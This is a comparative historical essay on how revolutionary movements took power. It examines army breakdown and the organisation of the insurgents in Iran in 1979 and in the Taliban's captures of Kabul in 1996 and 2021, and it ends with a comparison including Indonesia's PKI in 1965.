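The Shah then asked Shapour Bakhtiar, a veteran opposition politician, to form a government. Bakhtiar agreed on condition that the Shah leave the country, and the Shah flew to Egypt on January 16, 1979. Khomeini came back from France on February 1 to a crowd that Eisenstadt puts at more than three million. Four days later he appointed a rival government under Mehdi Bazargan, a liberal who had opposed the Shah for decades. On February 10 a group of air force technicians, the *homafars*, began an armed revolt in Tehran, and guerrillas joined them. On February 11 the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces declared the army neutral and ordered the troops back to their bases, and Bakhtiar's government fell.

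### How far the army came apart

The most widely cited desertion figures come from the military historian Steven Ward. As Eisenstadt reports them, absences averaged 100 to 200 a day at the start of 1978 and had reportedly passed 1,000 a day by the end of the year. This could mean that about 1,000 men, a quarter of 1% of the armed forces, were missing on a typical day. It could also mean that another 1,000 left every day, or about 30,000 a month, which was 7% of the total. But if departures had risen steadily to that rate over the year, about 200,000 men would have left by December, which is hard to reconcile with an army that was still largely in place. Either the rate jumped late in the year or the lower reading is closer to the truth.

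In July 1980, Iraqi intelligence estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 of the Iranian navy's more than 28,000 personnel had deserted after the Shah's fall, according to an assessment quoted by the blog Weapons and Warfare. Iraq invaded Iran two months later, so it had good reason to want an accurate number, but it was estimating from outside. It also judged that the navy had suffered least from the revolution, so the navy's desertions are a poor guide to the army's.

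On December 11, 1978, while crowds were marching, conscripts at the Lavizan barracks in Tehran killed more than a dozen officers. Soldiers rebelled elsewhere too, and commanders confined many units to barracks in response. According to Small Wars Journal, when the generals met on February 11, 1979, one of their main complaints was that the army was no longer reliable.

Khomeini worked to win over the shah's soldiers. He told his followers to appeal to soldiers rather than attack them, even if the soldiers shot at them, and he issued religious edicts demanding that soldiers defect. Demonstrators put flowers in rifles. Activists gave deserters civilian clothes and the fare home, and warned that anyone responsible for killings would be punished later. The conscripts, mostly sons of peasants and the urban poor, were the most likely to listen, while senior officers and career sergeants mostly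 stayed loyal.

This looks much like a deliberately caused collapse, but there is no comparison between barracks that activists reached and barracks they did not. The *homafars* also had their own grievance, because in 1977–78 the government had extended many of their contracts against their will and kept them out of better-paid civilian jobs. A year of facing crowds without suitable training or clear orders would have worn down even soldiers whom no activist had approached.

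Still, events happened in the opposite order from Russia. Petrograd's garrison dissolved while the Bolsheviks were a minor party, but the Shah's soldiers were still firing on crowds in the autumn of 1978, when the movement was already enormous. Abrahamian (2021), in *Structural Causes of the Iranian Revolution*, credits demonstrations and general strikes with destroying the army, and notes that the opposition used extensive force only in the monarchy's last three days.

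### Skocpol changes her theory

In her 1979 book, Theda Skocpol quoted with approval the idea that revolutions come and are not made. The Iranian Revolution seemed to be an exception, which she addressed in *Rentier state and Shi'a Islam in the Iranian Revolution* (Skocpol 1982). Understanding Society's *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran* quotes the three difficulties she listed. Very rapid modernization looked as though it might have caused the revolution by itself. The army and police, with more than 300,000 men, had become ineffective without losing a war or coming under pressure from abroad. She also wrote that if a mass movement had ever deliberately "made" a revolution, it was this one.

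Skocpol still attributed the revolution to a weak state, but she identified a different source of weakness. Iran was a rentier state, one that relies more on income from abroad (here, from oil) than on taxing its own people. Such a government doesn't need to bargain with landlords or merchants, so no class may have much reason to defend it. Iran's dominant class, as Skocpol described it, consisted of state officials, foreign investors and businessmen who depended on the state's favour.

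She also replaced the peasants in her theory with the traditional urban community around the bazaar, which gave Iranians a way to act together as villages had in France and Russia. Its members had their own money and a strong sense of solidarity. Shi'a Islam supplied a communications network and moral symbols. Including religion was a bigger change, since people in her earlier book had rebelled for their interests and not for ideas. But she still thought that religion and networks could sustain a deliberate revolution only where a vulnerable state faced groups with their own resources and solidarity.

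It is not clear that Iran met that condition in any useful sense. Defeat and bankruptcy are events that can be dated, but dependence on oil is a lasting feature of a country. Saudi Arabia also depended on oil, and its monarchy survived. Skocpol's amendment helps to explain why so few rich or powerful Iranians fought for the Shah, but not why he fell in 1979 rather than ten years earlier or later. Ritter, in *On the Role of Strategy in Nonviolent Revolutionary Social Change*, thinks the choice between revolutions that are made and revolutions that come is unhelpful, because the Iranian opposition's strategic decisions allowed it to exploit an opportunity. Kurzman set out to check whether there was an opportunity to exploit.

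### Did the state look weak, and did people think so?

Kurzman (1996) examined separately whether the Iranian state was vulnerable in 1978 and whether Iranians believed it was. Memar (2014) describes his method in *فرصت ساختاري يا فرصت تصوري؟*. Kurzman used journalists' reports, opposition leaflets and government documents from the time, including American papers that militants later seized from the embassy in Tehran. He also used later accounts from memoirs, oral histories, other researchers' interviews and his own. Iran had refused him a visa in 1989, so he went to Istanbul, approached Iranian traders and tourists with a tape recorder, and conducted more than a hundred interviews.

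He then examined four weaknesses that scholars had attributed to the Shah's government.

| Supposed weakness | Kurzman's evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Reforms had cost the Shah his supporters | Many injured groups wanted reform, not revolution, and few clerics followed Khomeini before 1978. Reforms also created new supporters in the army and industry. |
| Foreign pressure stopped him from using force | President Carter telephoned his support two days after Black Friday. Washington sent riot equipment that it had held back over human rights. |
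| His illness paralysed an overcentralized state | Troops regularly broke up protests with gunfire, arrested nearly every well-known opponent at least once, and forced strikers back to work. |
| He wavered between concessions and repression | He had combined the two for decades. The message was to stop protesting and get reforms, or carry on and risk death. |

Kurzman found that Iranians feared the state almost until the end of the revolution. In December 1978 a rumour spread that thousands of CIA agents were coming to crush the movement. People joined anyway, because they expected so many others to join. One man told Kurzman that he went out only to see what was happening, but decided to take part when he saw the size of the crowd.

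The liberals are a good test of theories of political opportunity because they watched the government closely. As those theories predict, they spoke up in 1977 when the Shah allowed more criticism, fell silent when he clamped down that November, and returned when he offered concessions in the summer of 1978. But in September they tried and failed to call off a mass demonstration, and over the next few months they joined a revolution that many of them did not want. The government had not become more tolerant in the meantime, but the movement had grown beyond the liberals' control.

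Kurzman compares opportunity to a door. In most theories of revolution, people notice that the door is open and walk through it. Iranians thought it was shut but came to believe there were enough of them to force it open.

Memar objects that Kurzman neglected the revolution's leaders as a source, gave too little weight to Shi'a ideas such as martyrdom, and left out the long-term causes by studying only the last two years. The last objection is fair, but the article was about why people joined when they did. Kurzman can answer the objection about martyrdom, because self-described fanatics who had sworn to die for the cause told him they ran when the security forces arrived.

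A more important limit is that most of this evidence concerns protesters. It shows that they did not need a weak state to act, but not that the state was strong enough to stop them once they did.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

In October 1978 the CIA expected the Shah to still be in office in late 1979, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected him to stay in power for another ten years. He left about a hundred days after the CIA's forecast. Kurzman (2004) argues in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* that even better analysts would not have predicted this, because there was no evidence that would have let them do so.

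For Kurzman, to explain an event is to say that anyone who had known certain facts beforehand would have expected it. But Iranians in 1978 did not know what they themselves would do, because their choices depended on guesses about other people's choices, and those guesses could change within days. In Kuran's threshold model, people reveal opinions that they had hidden. Kurzman thinks many opinions really changed, so a survey in 1977 could not have measured a willingness to revolt that did not yet exist. In early September, for example, Bazargan still wanted a constitutional monarchy and said he did not believe that clerics could run a government. In October he went to see Khomeini outside Paris and argued for taking part in elections. He failed to persuade Khomeini but joined him anyway.

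Kurzman quotes the historian Nikki Keddie, who replies that a revolution, like a storm, can be impossible to forecast and still possible to trace back to its causes. Kurzman answers that the causes scholars find afterwards often meant little to the people involved. For example, if inflation drove the revolution, it is odd that recently arrived construction workers, who suffered badly from the economic turmoil, were not more active in it.

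Kurzman has a good case that nobody can predict when a revolution will happen, and he held to it during the protests of 2022, when he wrote that revolutions are "inherently unpredictable". His argument is weaker as a case against explaining revolutions at all. An engineer can explain why a badly built dam burst and the one upstream did not, even if nobody could have predicted the year. Explaining the fall of the Shah's government in the same way requires looking at how its army worked.

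### The fault in the army's design

Keddie observed in *Iranian Revolutions in Comparative Perspective* that most early analysis blamed mistakes by the Shah and by various Americans. The Shah had cancer, diagnosed in 1973, and people who knew him describe him as indecisive. He also believed that Carter was plotting with the opposition to remove him. American support continued, as Kurzman says, but the Shah's mistaken doubts about it may have affected his decisions. In January 1979 Washington sent General Robert Huyser to steady the Iranian commanders. According to Ward, the generals wanted Huyser to tell them what to do, the Shah came to believe Huyser was arranging a deal with the revolutionaries, and the revolutionaries thought he was there to organize a coup.

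The structural reply is stronger when it focuses on the chain of command. The Shah required his service chiefs to report to him separately, forbade them to meet and plan together, and approved every troop movement and every promotion above major. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Eyewitness Revolution* (2018), Huyser called this "insurance against a military coup". It also meant that nobody else could run the army. Once the Shah had gone, the generals could not decide whether to support Bakhtiar, join Khomeini or seize power themselves. *How the Shah's Imperial Army Failed to Protect the Pahlavi Dynasty* likewise dates the army's malfunction to Bakhtiar's 37 days in office.

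The Shah's successors seem to have drawn the same lesson. They set up several overlapping forces, some trained specifically for riots. When army and Revolutionary Guard units near Qazvin refused to suppress riots in August 1994, the government flew in special units, a reserve the Shah had lacked, and they put the riots down.

None of this had brought the government down before 1978. The command system suited the Shah as long as he was there to run it, and he left because the movement had made the country ungovernable. He had rejected proposals to kill 100,000 people, bomb Qom or execute 700 clerics, so nobody knows whether conscripts would have carried out such orders. Through the autumn they mostly obeyed the orders he did give.

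The movement largely caused the state breakdown that preceded Khomeini's takeover. Iran is consistent with the claim that radicals cannot win while the army obeys the government, but it contradicts the idea that they can only wait for a war or a bankruptcy to end that obedience.

### Millions of marchers and a small core

Most of the millions who marched were not Khomeini's followers. They included liberals, communists, students, feminists, Kurds and some Iranian Jews. A banker said in 1978 that he supported Khomeini "for now", as the best hope of getting rid of the country's leeches. Another protester hated Khomeini but hated the Shah more.

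Far fewer people wanted clerical rule and worked for it. They had no party until they founded the Islamic Republican Party in February 1979, so no membership figure exists to compare with the Bolsheviks'. Khomeini's former students and a secret Revolutionary Council in Tehran formed the core of the group. The council kept no minutes for fear of the police. The group could not start a revolution at will. When Khomeini called for widespread rebellion in 1977, hardly anyone responded.

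Scholars disagree about how much the mosques helped the radicals. Parsa's *Social Origins of the Iranian Revolution* describes a coalition of classes, led by part of the clergy, that used mosques as safe places to gather. The clergy did have a national network and an income that came mainly from believers rather than the state. But Kurzman found that senior clerics often turned protesters away, and that radicals never regarded the mosques as safe. From late 1977 the radicals took over the mosques by publicly inviting moderate clerics to join the movement, which forced the clerics to cooperate or step aside. Kurzman's *Organizational Opportunity and Social Movement Mobilization* concludes that this mobilization came before the political opening in Iran. The core therefore had to win the network during the revolution. By the time the Shah left, it had largely done so, and no rival had anything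 comparable.

### How the core beat its allies

Khomeini's allies expected to use him and then push him aside. He encouraged that expectation by saying little in public about clerical rule and suggesting that he would retire or only give advice. The liberals, who got the ministries in February 1979, had no armed men. The left had guerrillas and a growing following but had started too late to catch up.

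Crowds had looted the armouries, so power now depended on armed men. Local revolutionary committees, many of them based in mosques, policed the streets and made arrests without asking Bazargan's ministers. In May Khomeini ordered the creation of the Revolutionary Guards as a counterweight to the regular army. The Basij, a volunteer militia, followed in April 1980. These forces still protect the Islamic Republic. Age of Revolutions (2026) noted that its surviving leadership was still in charge after an uprising and a foreign attack in early 2026.

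The new rulers kept the Shah's army, much as the Bolsheviks had kept the tsar's officers. They executed many senior generals, appointed clerics to watch the rest, and used the troops against Kurds, Turkmens, Baluchis and Arabs who wanted autonomy. After uncovering a plot for an air force coup in July 1980, the government purged the army much more deeply. As many as 12,000 servicemen lost their posts in the revolution's first eighteen months.

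The hostage crisis ended what power the liberals had left. On November 4, 1979, after Carter let the Shah into the United States for medical treatment, student militants seized the American embassy and took 66 hostages. They suspected Bazargan of trying to repair relations with Washington. He wanted the hostages freed, but Khomeini backed the students, and Bazargan resigned on November 6. Four weeks later, voters approved a constitution that made Khomeini commander-in-chief. The students also published embassy papers that embarrassed liberals who had met American diplomats.

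Rival clerics and the left lasted a little longer. Ayatollah Mohammad Kazem Shariatmadari, who was at least Khomeini's equal in religious rank, objected to the powers the constitution gave to a single cleric. His supporters took over the television station in Tabriz in December 1979, but Khomeini's forces regained control and Shariatmadari's party soon dissolved. In June 1981 Khomeini dismissed the elected president, Abolhassan Banisadr, who had allied himself with the Mojahedin, an armed leftist Islamic group. The Mojahedin fought back with bombings and assassinations, and the government executed thousands of its opponents over the following year.

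By then the coalition had shrunk to what *The Iranian Revolution Then And Now* describes as a highly committed base among the clergy, the urban poor and the lower middle class. That base was enough because it had the guns. Cambodia's communists had needed a popular prince as a figurehead and later had to get rid of him, but in Iran the leader of the core was himself the most popular man in the country. It is therefore hard to say how far the committees and the Guards would have got without him. But they became powerful only after the Shah had left, so they explain who took over his state much better than how he lost it.

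## Afghanistan 1996 and 2021: the same movement and two kinds of collapse

The Taliban captured Kabul twice, twenty-five years apart. In 1996 they were one of several armed groups in a country whose national army had already broken up. In 2021 they faced a government with about 300,000 soldiers and police on its books, an air force and billions of dollars a year from abroad. Comparing two victories by one movement in one country avoids many of the differences that complicate a comparison of, say, Russia with Iran. But the Taliban had changed in between, having governed and then fought a long insurgency.

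### After the army broke up

Clark (2021), in *Afghanistan's conflict in 2021 (2)*, a study for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, attributes the fall of President Najibullah's government to the end of Soviet support. Najibullah had used Soviet money to pay militia commanders, who revolted when it stopped, three years after Soviet troops left in 1989. Abdul Rashid Dostum, the strongest of them in the north, joined forces with Ahmad Shah Massoud, an opposing guerrilla commander. In April 1992 army units in Kabul dissolved or went over to rival factions, mostly along ethnic lines.

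The soldiers kept their weapons, and the factions fought each other for the capital. By 1994 Burhanuddin Rabbani was president and Massoud commanded his forces, but parts of Kabul kept changing hands. Around Kandahar, in the south, local commanders ran checkpoints where their men robbed and raped travellers. The Taliban formed after the army split and had no part in this breakdown.

### From a few dozen students to the edge of Kabul

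The best early record of the movement's growth is *Background information on the Taliban movement*, which researchers for Canada's refugee board compiled from press reports in mid-1995.

| Date | Reported strength | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 or 1994 | 30–50 | Mullah Mohammad Omar gathers religious students near Kandahar |
| September 1994 | About 100 | They attack a checkpoint whose commander was charging heavy tolls |
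| November 1994 | 2,500 | They take the city of Kandahar |
| February 1995 | 25,000 | They reach the southern approaches to Kabul |

These are journalists' estimates, and the reports differ on much else, including how the movement started. But if the last two figures are even roughly right, the Taliban grew tenfold in about three months, faster than any movement can train cadres. Thousands of students came from religious schools in Pakistan, often with their teachers, so they knew one another and were used to taking instruction. Veterans of earlier wars also joined, including many former communist soldiers. By February the Taliban had captured more than 200 tanks and a dozen fighter jets, which Mullah Omar's original students presumably did not know how to operate.

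The Taliban usually tried persuasion first, sending religious envoys ahead of their troops to ask commanders, in the name of the Koran, to disarm and take down their roadblocks. Most complied, and some contributed money and vehicles. The Taliban reportedly also paid commanders to change sides. Merchants in Kandahar and across the border in Quetta supported the movement because they wanted open roads. Uruzgan and Zabul provinces fell with hardly a shot, and four days of fighting for Kandahar killed about fifty people.

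This method stopped working when the Taliban met an army that would fight. In February 1995 they drove Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, who led one of the largest factions, from his headquarters south of Kabul, but Massoud's troops pushed them out of it in March. As they retreated, they fired rockets into the capital, killing civilians and losing much of their popularity there. By the end of April Massoud had forced them nearly 100 kilometres back towards Kandahar, and in June government forces reportedly took two western provinces from them. The Taliban recovered, captured the western city of Herat in September 1995 and entered Kabul a year later.

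### What Pakistan contributed

Pakistan's support is the usual explanation for that recovery. Elias (2007), in *Pakistan*, published declassified American documents on that support. In December 1994 an informant told the State Department that Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, was deeply involved in the capture of Kandahar. A year later a Russian diplomat in Pakistan said the country was giving the Taliban "modest financial assistance", fuel, logistics and training. The diplomat thought that most of the Taliban's money came from Afghan traders, and that Iran was helping Rabbani's government more than Pakistan was helping the Taliban. But in February 1996 a Taliban official told the Americans that Pakistan used Afghan traders to pass money to the movement, so some of the traders' money may have been Pakistan's.

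Pakistan later put its total aid up to the end of 1996 at 20 million rupees, about half a million dollars. According to Gandhi (2004), the American ambassador pointed out that this figure left out benefits such as access to Pakistani wheat.

The most specific evidence of Pakistani support dates from just after the fall of Kabul. On October 2, 1996, an American consulate reported that a contact had seen 30 to 35 sealed ISI trucks and 15 to 20 fuel tankers waiting at the border. Another report that month described munitions convoys that left late in the evening with their loads disguised. According to a November report, men from Pakistan's Frontier Corps were helping with command and training and, when necessary, fighting. The documents establish that Pakistan was a serious sponsor by the autumn of 1996, but they are much less clear about how far the campaign that captured Kabul had depended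 on that support.

A foreign sponsor was not enough by itself. Hekmatyar had Pakistan's backing in 1992 but failed to take Kabul, and by January 1995 he controlled no important city. Dostum had the country's largest army and never took Kabul either. The Taliban were a new movement, yet they overtook both men. They had a reputation for stopping robbery on the roads, a supply of recruits from the religious schools and an offer that local commanders could accept without losing face. The effect of these advantages is hard to separate from that of Pakistan's help, which arrived at about the same time.

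### Why they could not win before 2021

In late 2001, American bombing and Afghan ground forces destroyed the Taliban government within weeks. According to START's *BAAD*, a database of militant groups, some members returned to ordinary life, while most of the leaders fled to Pakistan, where they later formed a governing council, the Quetta Shura. Clark says Mullah Omar had offered to surrender but was refused.

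For the next few years the movement was too weak to threaten Kabul. Clark argues that the Americans and their Afghan allies then revived it by hunting for an insurgency that did not exist. At least 20 of the first 30 provincial governors were militia commanders or strongmen. Some had personal enemies detained by telling American troops that these people were Taliban. Soldiers forced their way into homes, and Afghan units extorted money from prisoners. This fits Goodwin's argument that governments create revolutionary movements by leaving people no other outlet. But the Taliban also had a safe base in Pakistan from which to recruit people who had been wronged.

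By 2015 the Taliban could capture a city but not keep it. That autumn they took Kunduz, the first provincial capital to fall since 2001, while an army corps in Helmand province collapsed. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the American government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, describes how American forces repeatedly intervened. Special forces and aircraft helped the Afghans retake Kunduz after fifteen days, and marines returned to Helmand. The Americans intervened again when the Taliban entered the city of Ghazni in 2018. In the autumn of 2020, even after agreeing to leave, they used airstrikes to drive back attacks around Kandahar and Lashkar Gah, the capital of Helmand.

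Parts of the Afghan army had therefore failed well before 2021, and the United States had repaired the damage each time. The Taliban adapted to this, so although they could have tried to seize many rural district centres, they chose not to, as Clark observes, until the United States said it was leaving.

### The two forces in 2021

On paper, the Afghan forces outnumbered the Taliban by roughly four or five to one at the end of April 2021. They had more than 307,000 listed members, and United Nations monitors had put the Taliban at between 55,000 and 85,000 fighters the year before. Space War's *How do the Afghan forces and the Taliban compare* cites an estimate by Jonathan Schroden, a military analyst at the think tank CNA, that only about 180,000 government personnel were available for combat on a given day.

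Those 180,000 were about 96,000 soldiers and 83,000 police. The Taliban had some 60,000 full-time fighters, supported by perhaps 90,000 members of local militias. So the army had about three soldiers for every two full-time Taliban fighters, while the police, who mostly held ground, were slightly fewer than the militia members. The government also had to guard thousands of checkpoints, and the Taliban could choose which ones to attack.

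As in Cambodia, some of the men on the payroll may not have existed. A former finance minister alleged that most did not. But Shah Mahmud Miakhel, who was acting defence minister until March 2021, told the Afghanistan Analysts Network that a biometric pay system had removed ghost soldiers from the army, and that about 30% of those enrolled were normally on leave, injured or captured. He conceded that there was more room for fraud in the police, where only 60–80% were in the system. Both men had reputations to protect, but even by Miakhel's account, far fewer men were available to fight than were enrolled.

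The government's real advantage was its attack aircraft and helicopters, since the Taliban had almost no aircraft. However, foreign contractors did most of the government's aircraft maintenance.

### An army built around someone else's aircraft

SIGAR interviewed more than 40 American and Afghan officials for its report, and drew on over 100 earlier interviews and hundreds of documents. The Defense and State Departments refused access to their staff and mostly declined to answer questions. The inspectors could not interview General Scott Miller, the last American commander to run the war, or see the secret annexes to the withdrawal agreement. They relied heavily on former Afghan officials, who had reason to blame Washington.

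The report identifies six short-term causes of the collapse:

- the American decision to withdraw, which destroyed morale;
- the abrupt reduction in American military support, especially airstrikes;
- the Afghan forces' continuing inability to sustain themselves;
- President Ashraf Ghani's repeated changes of commander and appointment of loyalists;
- the government's failure to prepare a national security plan; and
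- the Taliban's skill in exploiting these weaknesses.

The report to Congress lists six shorter-term causes of the Afghan forces' failure, only one of which concerns the Taliban, partly because Congress had asked why the Afghan forces failed. It adds eight longer-term causes, including corruption, poorly trained advisers and an American timetable too short for building an army. It does not rank the causes.

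American and Taliban envoys signed the withdrawal agreement in Doha in February 2020 without the Afghan government. The United States promised that all foreign troops and contractors would leave. In return, the Taliban agreed not to attack the Americans, but they could go on attacking Afghan forces. Under American pressure, Ghani also released 5,000 Taliban prisoners in exchange for 1,000 prisoners held by the Taliban. Many of the freed Taliban went back to the war, and one of them led the assault on Lashkar Gah in the summer of 2021.

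SIGAR counts 7,423 American airstrikes in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020, a fall of 78%. (Clark gives the same figures as numbers of weapons dropped, but one strike can use several.) Nearly half of the 2020 strikes came in the two months before the agreement. For the rest of the year they averaged about 85 a month, down from about 620 a month in 2019. Sami Sadat, who commanded the government's troops in Helmand, told the inspectors that American aircraft would now strike only fighters who were shooting within 150 metres of a checkpoint. The Taliban could wait farther away until the planes left to refuel.

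Maintenance was a less visible problem. Afghan mechanics could maintain Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters, and in 2017 American trainers expected them to do so without outside help by 2019. But the United States was already replacing the Mi-17s with more complicated American Black Hawks, partly because of its dispute with Russia over Crimea. The switch delayed self-sufficiency until at least 2030. After most of the maintenance contractors left in the spring of 2021, the share of Black Hawks fit to fly fell from 77% to 39% by June. The Taliban had cut so many roads that isolated bases depended on helicopters for food and ammunition.

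Ghani made matters worse by replacing much of the security leadership in 2021. Sharan (2022), in *What Went Wrong*, found that 35 of the 68 most senior officials in the Interior Ministry, which ran the police, lost their posts or were moved between March and June. Most of those removed or demoted were Tajiks with links to Massoud's old network, and the changes favoured Pashtuns loyal to the president. Sharan interviewed officials in May and June, before the government fell, so hindsight cannot have shaped what they said about the damage. Ghani also replaced more than half the district police chiefs and almost all the army's corps commanders. As a result, a besieged officer might not know whom to call for help, or whether that person would still be in charge the next day.

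### Ten days or several years

The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on August 6, 2021, and ten days later they had taken 33 of the country's 34 provinces. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said that nobody had seen anything to suggest that the army and government would collapse in 11 days.

The Afghan army had been losing ground for years before the 2021 collapse. According to one long-running count, the number of districts under government control fell from 217 in November 2017 to 129 in April 2021, out of roughly 400. In early 2021, Taliban-controlled areas already surrounded 15 of the 34 provincial capitals.

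| 2021 | Government control | Contested | Taliban control |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 129 | 194 | 77 |
| Mid-June | 94 | 201 | 104 |
| Mid-July | 73 | 118 | 216 |

"Control" is a matter of judgement. On May 1 the government still held all but 31 of the district centres, the small towns where officials had their offices, but in many of them officials and soldiers could not safely leave town. This helps explain how the Taliban took 127 district centres by the end of June. The government won back only 10 of them that month. When the cities came under attack in August, the troops who might have relieved them were exhausted or surrounded.

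The army also fought more than the ten-day story suggests. In June the Taliban killed about two dozen elite commandos, including a well-known officer, in the northern province of Faryab. Police in Lashkar Gah held their headquarters through a 20-day siege. Soldiers in Kunduz told a resident that they had run out of bread. By August 15, when Ghani fled, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved, but the corps in Helmand kept fighting for two more days until it received an order to stop.

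The longer timescale suggests the Taliban deserve more credit for the collapse. If the army had fallen apart in only ten days, its sponsor's departure might have been enough to explain it. Sieges in dozens of places are much harder to explain without an organization that had put people there beforehand.

### How a garrison surrendered

Paktia, a mainly Pashtun province on the Pakistani border, shows how the Taliban prepared. In late June and early July 2021, 11 of its 14 districts fell within six days, although more than 1,000 soldiers, police and other forces were defending them. *The Domino Effect in Paktia and the Fall of Zurmat* (Ruttig and Sadat, 2021) reconstructs events from interviews with residents and officials and from Afghan media reports.

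For years the tribes had kept both the government and the Taliban at a distance and persuaded the Taliban not to set up bases. From about 2018 the Taliban established themselves in remote areas. That year, elders in one district brokered an agreement under which the government dismantled its posts outside the district centre and neither side entered the other's territory. The fighting stopped, which pleased residents. The Taliban settled disputes in their area, often by sending people back to the elders' council. This was a modest form of shadow government, the courts and officials that the insurgents ran in place of the state's. It also gave the Taliban a working relationship with the people who would later carry their offers to besieged soldiers.

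The Taliban usually began the offensive by mining the roads. Once a garrison could not get supplies, elders visited it and explained that no one was coming to help. The soldiers could leave alive if they handed over their weapons and vehicles. The Taliban repeated the offer through mosque loudspeakers and on social media, and threatened to kill anyone who refused. They also warned soldiers' mothers to bring their sons home. In neighbouring Paktika, a resident told the Afghanistan Analysts Network that each man who surrendered received 5,000 afghanis, roughly $60, for the journey.

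Every surrender made the next more likely. It freed Taliban fighters to move on, supplied them with weapons and left the neighbouring post more isolated. The Taliban also filmed men going home unharmed, which showed viewers that surrender was safe and that others were choosing it. This cascade resembles the one in Kuran's model of protest, except that the Taliban were also making it physically more dangerous to hold out.

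The Taliban also spread rumours that Washington had secretly agreed to hand over the country. Schroden told SIGAR that such misinformation appeared to have done more damage than anything in the Doha agreement. The government had little to counter it with, and its defence ministry mostly published implausible counts of dead Taliban.

Zurmat's garrison was an exception in Paktia, holding out for almost two months. But reinforcements never came, the districts around it fell, and on July 2 the administration accepted a withdrawal that local elders had negotiated. Ruttig and Sadat heard that elsewhere in the province hundreds of men had surrendered to very few Taliban. In Mirzaka, the government had local support, and a tribal assembly had voted in 2019 to keep the Taliban out, but the post there had no supplies and fell after a ten-day siege.

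The Taliban chose carefully where to start. About half the districts they took in May and June were in the north, where resistance to them had been fiercest in the 1990s, and Clark notes that most of their officials and fighters there were local men. They held off attacking several eastern provinces, where Pashtuns friendlier to the government might have fought hard, until the government was plainly losing. They also seized border crossings early and began collecting the customs duties.

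The Taliban did not bring about every surrender. In some districts, soldiers said their own superiors had ordered them to withdraw. The Taliban's promised amnesty also proved unreliable. Clark cites a report in which Human Rights Watch accused the Taliban of using amnesty registration to find former members of the security forces and then killing some of them. But most of this became known after the garrisons had decided to surrender.

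### American withdrawal or Taliban strength?

Lashkar Gah is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of American support. The Taliban attacked it in October 2020, and American airstrikes helped drive them back. They attacked again the following summer and captured it on August 13. By then the Americans had almost finished leaving, while the Taliban had not become several times stronger in those ten months. Together with Kunduz in 2015 and Ghazni in 2018, this suggests that American support had kept the Taliban from holding cities since at least 2015. In the first years after 2001, their own weakness would have been enough to stop them.

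The comparison is imperfect because Ghani had replaced so many commanders in the meantime. American aircraft also bombed Taliban positions in August 2021, but the cities still fell. A few late strikes could not restore the soldiers' belief that someone would rescue them.

Governments do not always fall this quickly after a sponsor withdraws. Najibullah lasted three years without Soviet troops, and Cambodia's republic lasted twenty months without American bombers, but Ghani's government fell while foreign money was still arriving. Clark attributes part of the difference to the sponsors' conduct, since Moscow spent its final years in Afghanistan strengthening Najibullah, whereas Washington undermined Ghani by negotiating without him. The Taliban's position around the cities must also explain part of the difference.

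Suppose the government has two helicopters, and each can supply five besieged posts. If the Taliban have surrounded five posts, the government can lose one helicopter and still feed every garrison, but if they have surrounded ten, the same loss leaves five garrisons without food. The departure of the contractors did so much harm because the Taliban had already cut the roads. Cutting the roads had achieved less while American aircraft could reach the posts.

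On this evidence, American support prevented a Taliban victory until 2021. With twice as many fighters in 2018, the Taliban would probably have attacked more cities and drawn more American bombing without capturing Kabul. Once American support ended, the Taliban's organization strongly affected how fast the state fell. Clark judges that the government's weakness, not the attackers' strength, drove the collapse. That is persuasive for the last two weeks, when some cities gave up without a fight, but less so for May and June, when garrisons were surrendering to besiegers who had spent years getting into position.

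The Taliban's organization also affected what happened after the government collapsed. In 1992 the army split among rival factions, and civil war followed. In 2021 most soldiers handed their weapons to a single movement, the Taliban, which controlled almost the whole country within a month.

The Taliban helped bring about the American withdrawal. Two American presidents wanted to leave, largely because of the long insurgency. The Taliban then kept the Kabul government out of the negotiations and secured the release of their prisoners. A movement of fifty students could not have done any of this, and if the Taliban had still been that small, the Americans could have left without the government falling.

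## Strong movements that lost and collapses that others won

Testing the claims about breakdown and organization requires two kinds of cases beyond the five takeovers: large movements that faced obedient armies, and broken states where no radical movement held power for long.

The table sorts eight cases by whether the army held together and whether the movement was strong. A movement counts as strong if, before the crisis, its leaders could get their instructions carried out across much of the country or govern part of it.

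| | Strong movement | Weak or loosely organized movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Army intact** | Indonesia, 1965: party destroyed. El Salvador, 1989: offensive failed | Nepal, 2025: government fell, but protesters did not take office. Iran, January 2026: protests crushed |
| **Army broken or hollow** | Syria, 2024: movement took power | Germany, 1918–19: radicals defeated. Hungary, 1919: radicals governed for 133 days. Somalia, 1991: no national government |

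### Three million members and no army

Indonesia's Communist Party, the PKI, had fewer than 10,000 members at the start of the 1950s and claimed about three million by 1965. That was roughly one Indonesian in 35, compared with about one Russian in 500 for the Bolsheviks in October 1917. The PKI was the largest communist party outside the communist countries. It won 16% of the vote in the 1955 election, and its unions, peasant leagues, and women's and youth organizations claimed many millions more members. President Sukarno protected it as a counterweight to the generals.

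The party had hardly any weapons. In 1965 it proposed arming workers and peasants as a "fifth force" alongside the army, navy, air force and police, but only a couple of thousand people had received training by September. It also had secret contacts among officers. On the night of September 30, a group led by a lieutenant colonel in the palace guard kidnapped and killed six generals. General Suharto, who commanded the army's strategic reserve, regained control of Jakarta in about a day. The historian John Roosa concluded in *Pretext for Mass Murder* (2006) that the party's leader, D. N. Aidit, and a secret bureau under him had helped plan the action, while most of the party knew nothing about it.

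The army blamed the whole party. Over the next few months soldiers and civilian militias killed about half a million people, by the usual estimate, and detained around a million. Troops shot Aidit in November. Geoffrey Robinson's *The Killing Season* (2018) shows that the timing and scale of the killing varied with the attitude of regional commanders and the troops available to them. In parts of Central Java, where some units sympathized with the party, mass killing began only after Suharto sent in paratroopers.

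The PKI's defeat is the clearest example of cadres failing to overcome an army that obeyed orders. But its three million members might have done better if they had trained as guerrillas. The party had prepared for elections and rallies, and many members waited for Sukarno to rescue them. The army also had allies with large organizations of their own, including the youth wing of Nahdlatul Ulama, a Muslim association with millions of followers.

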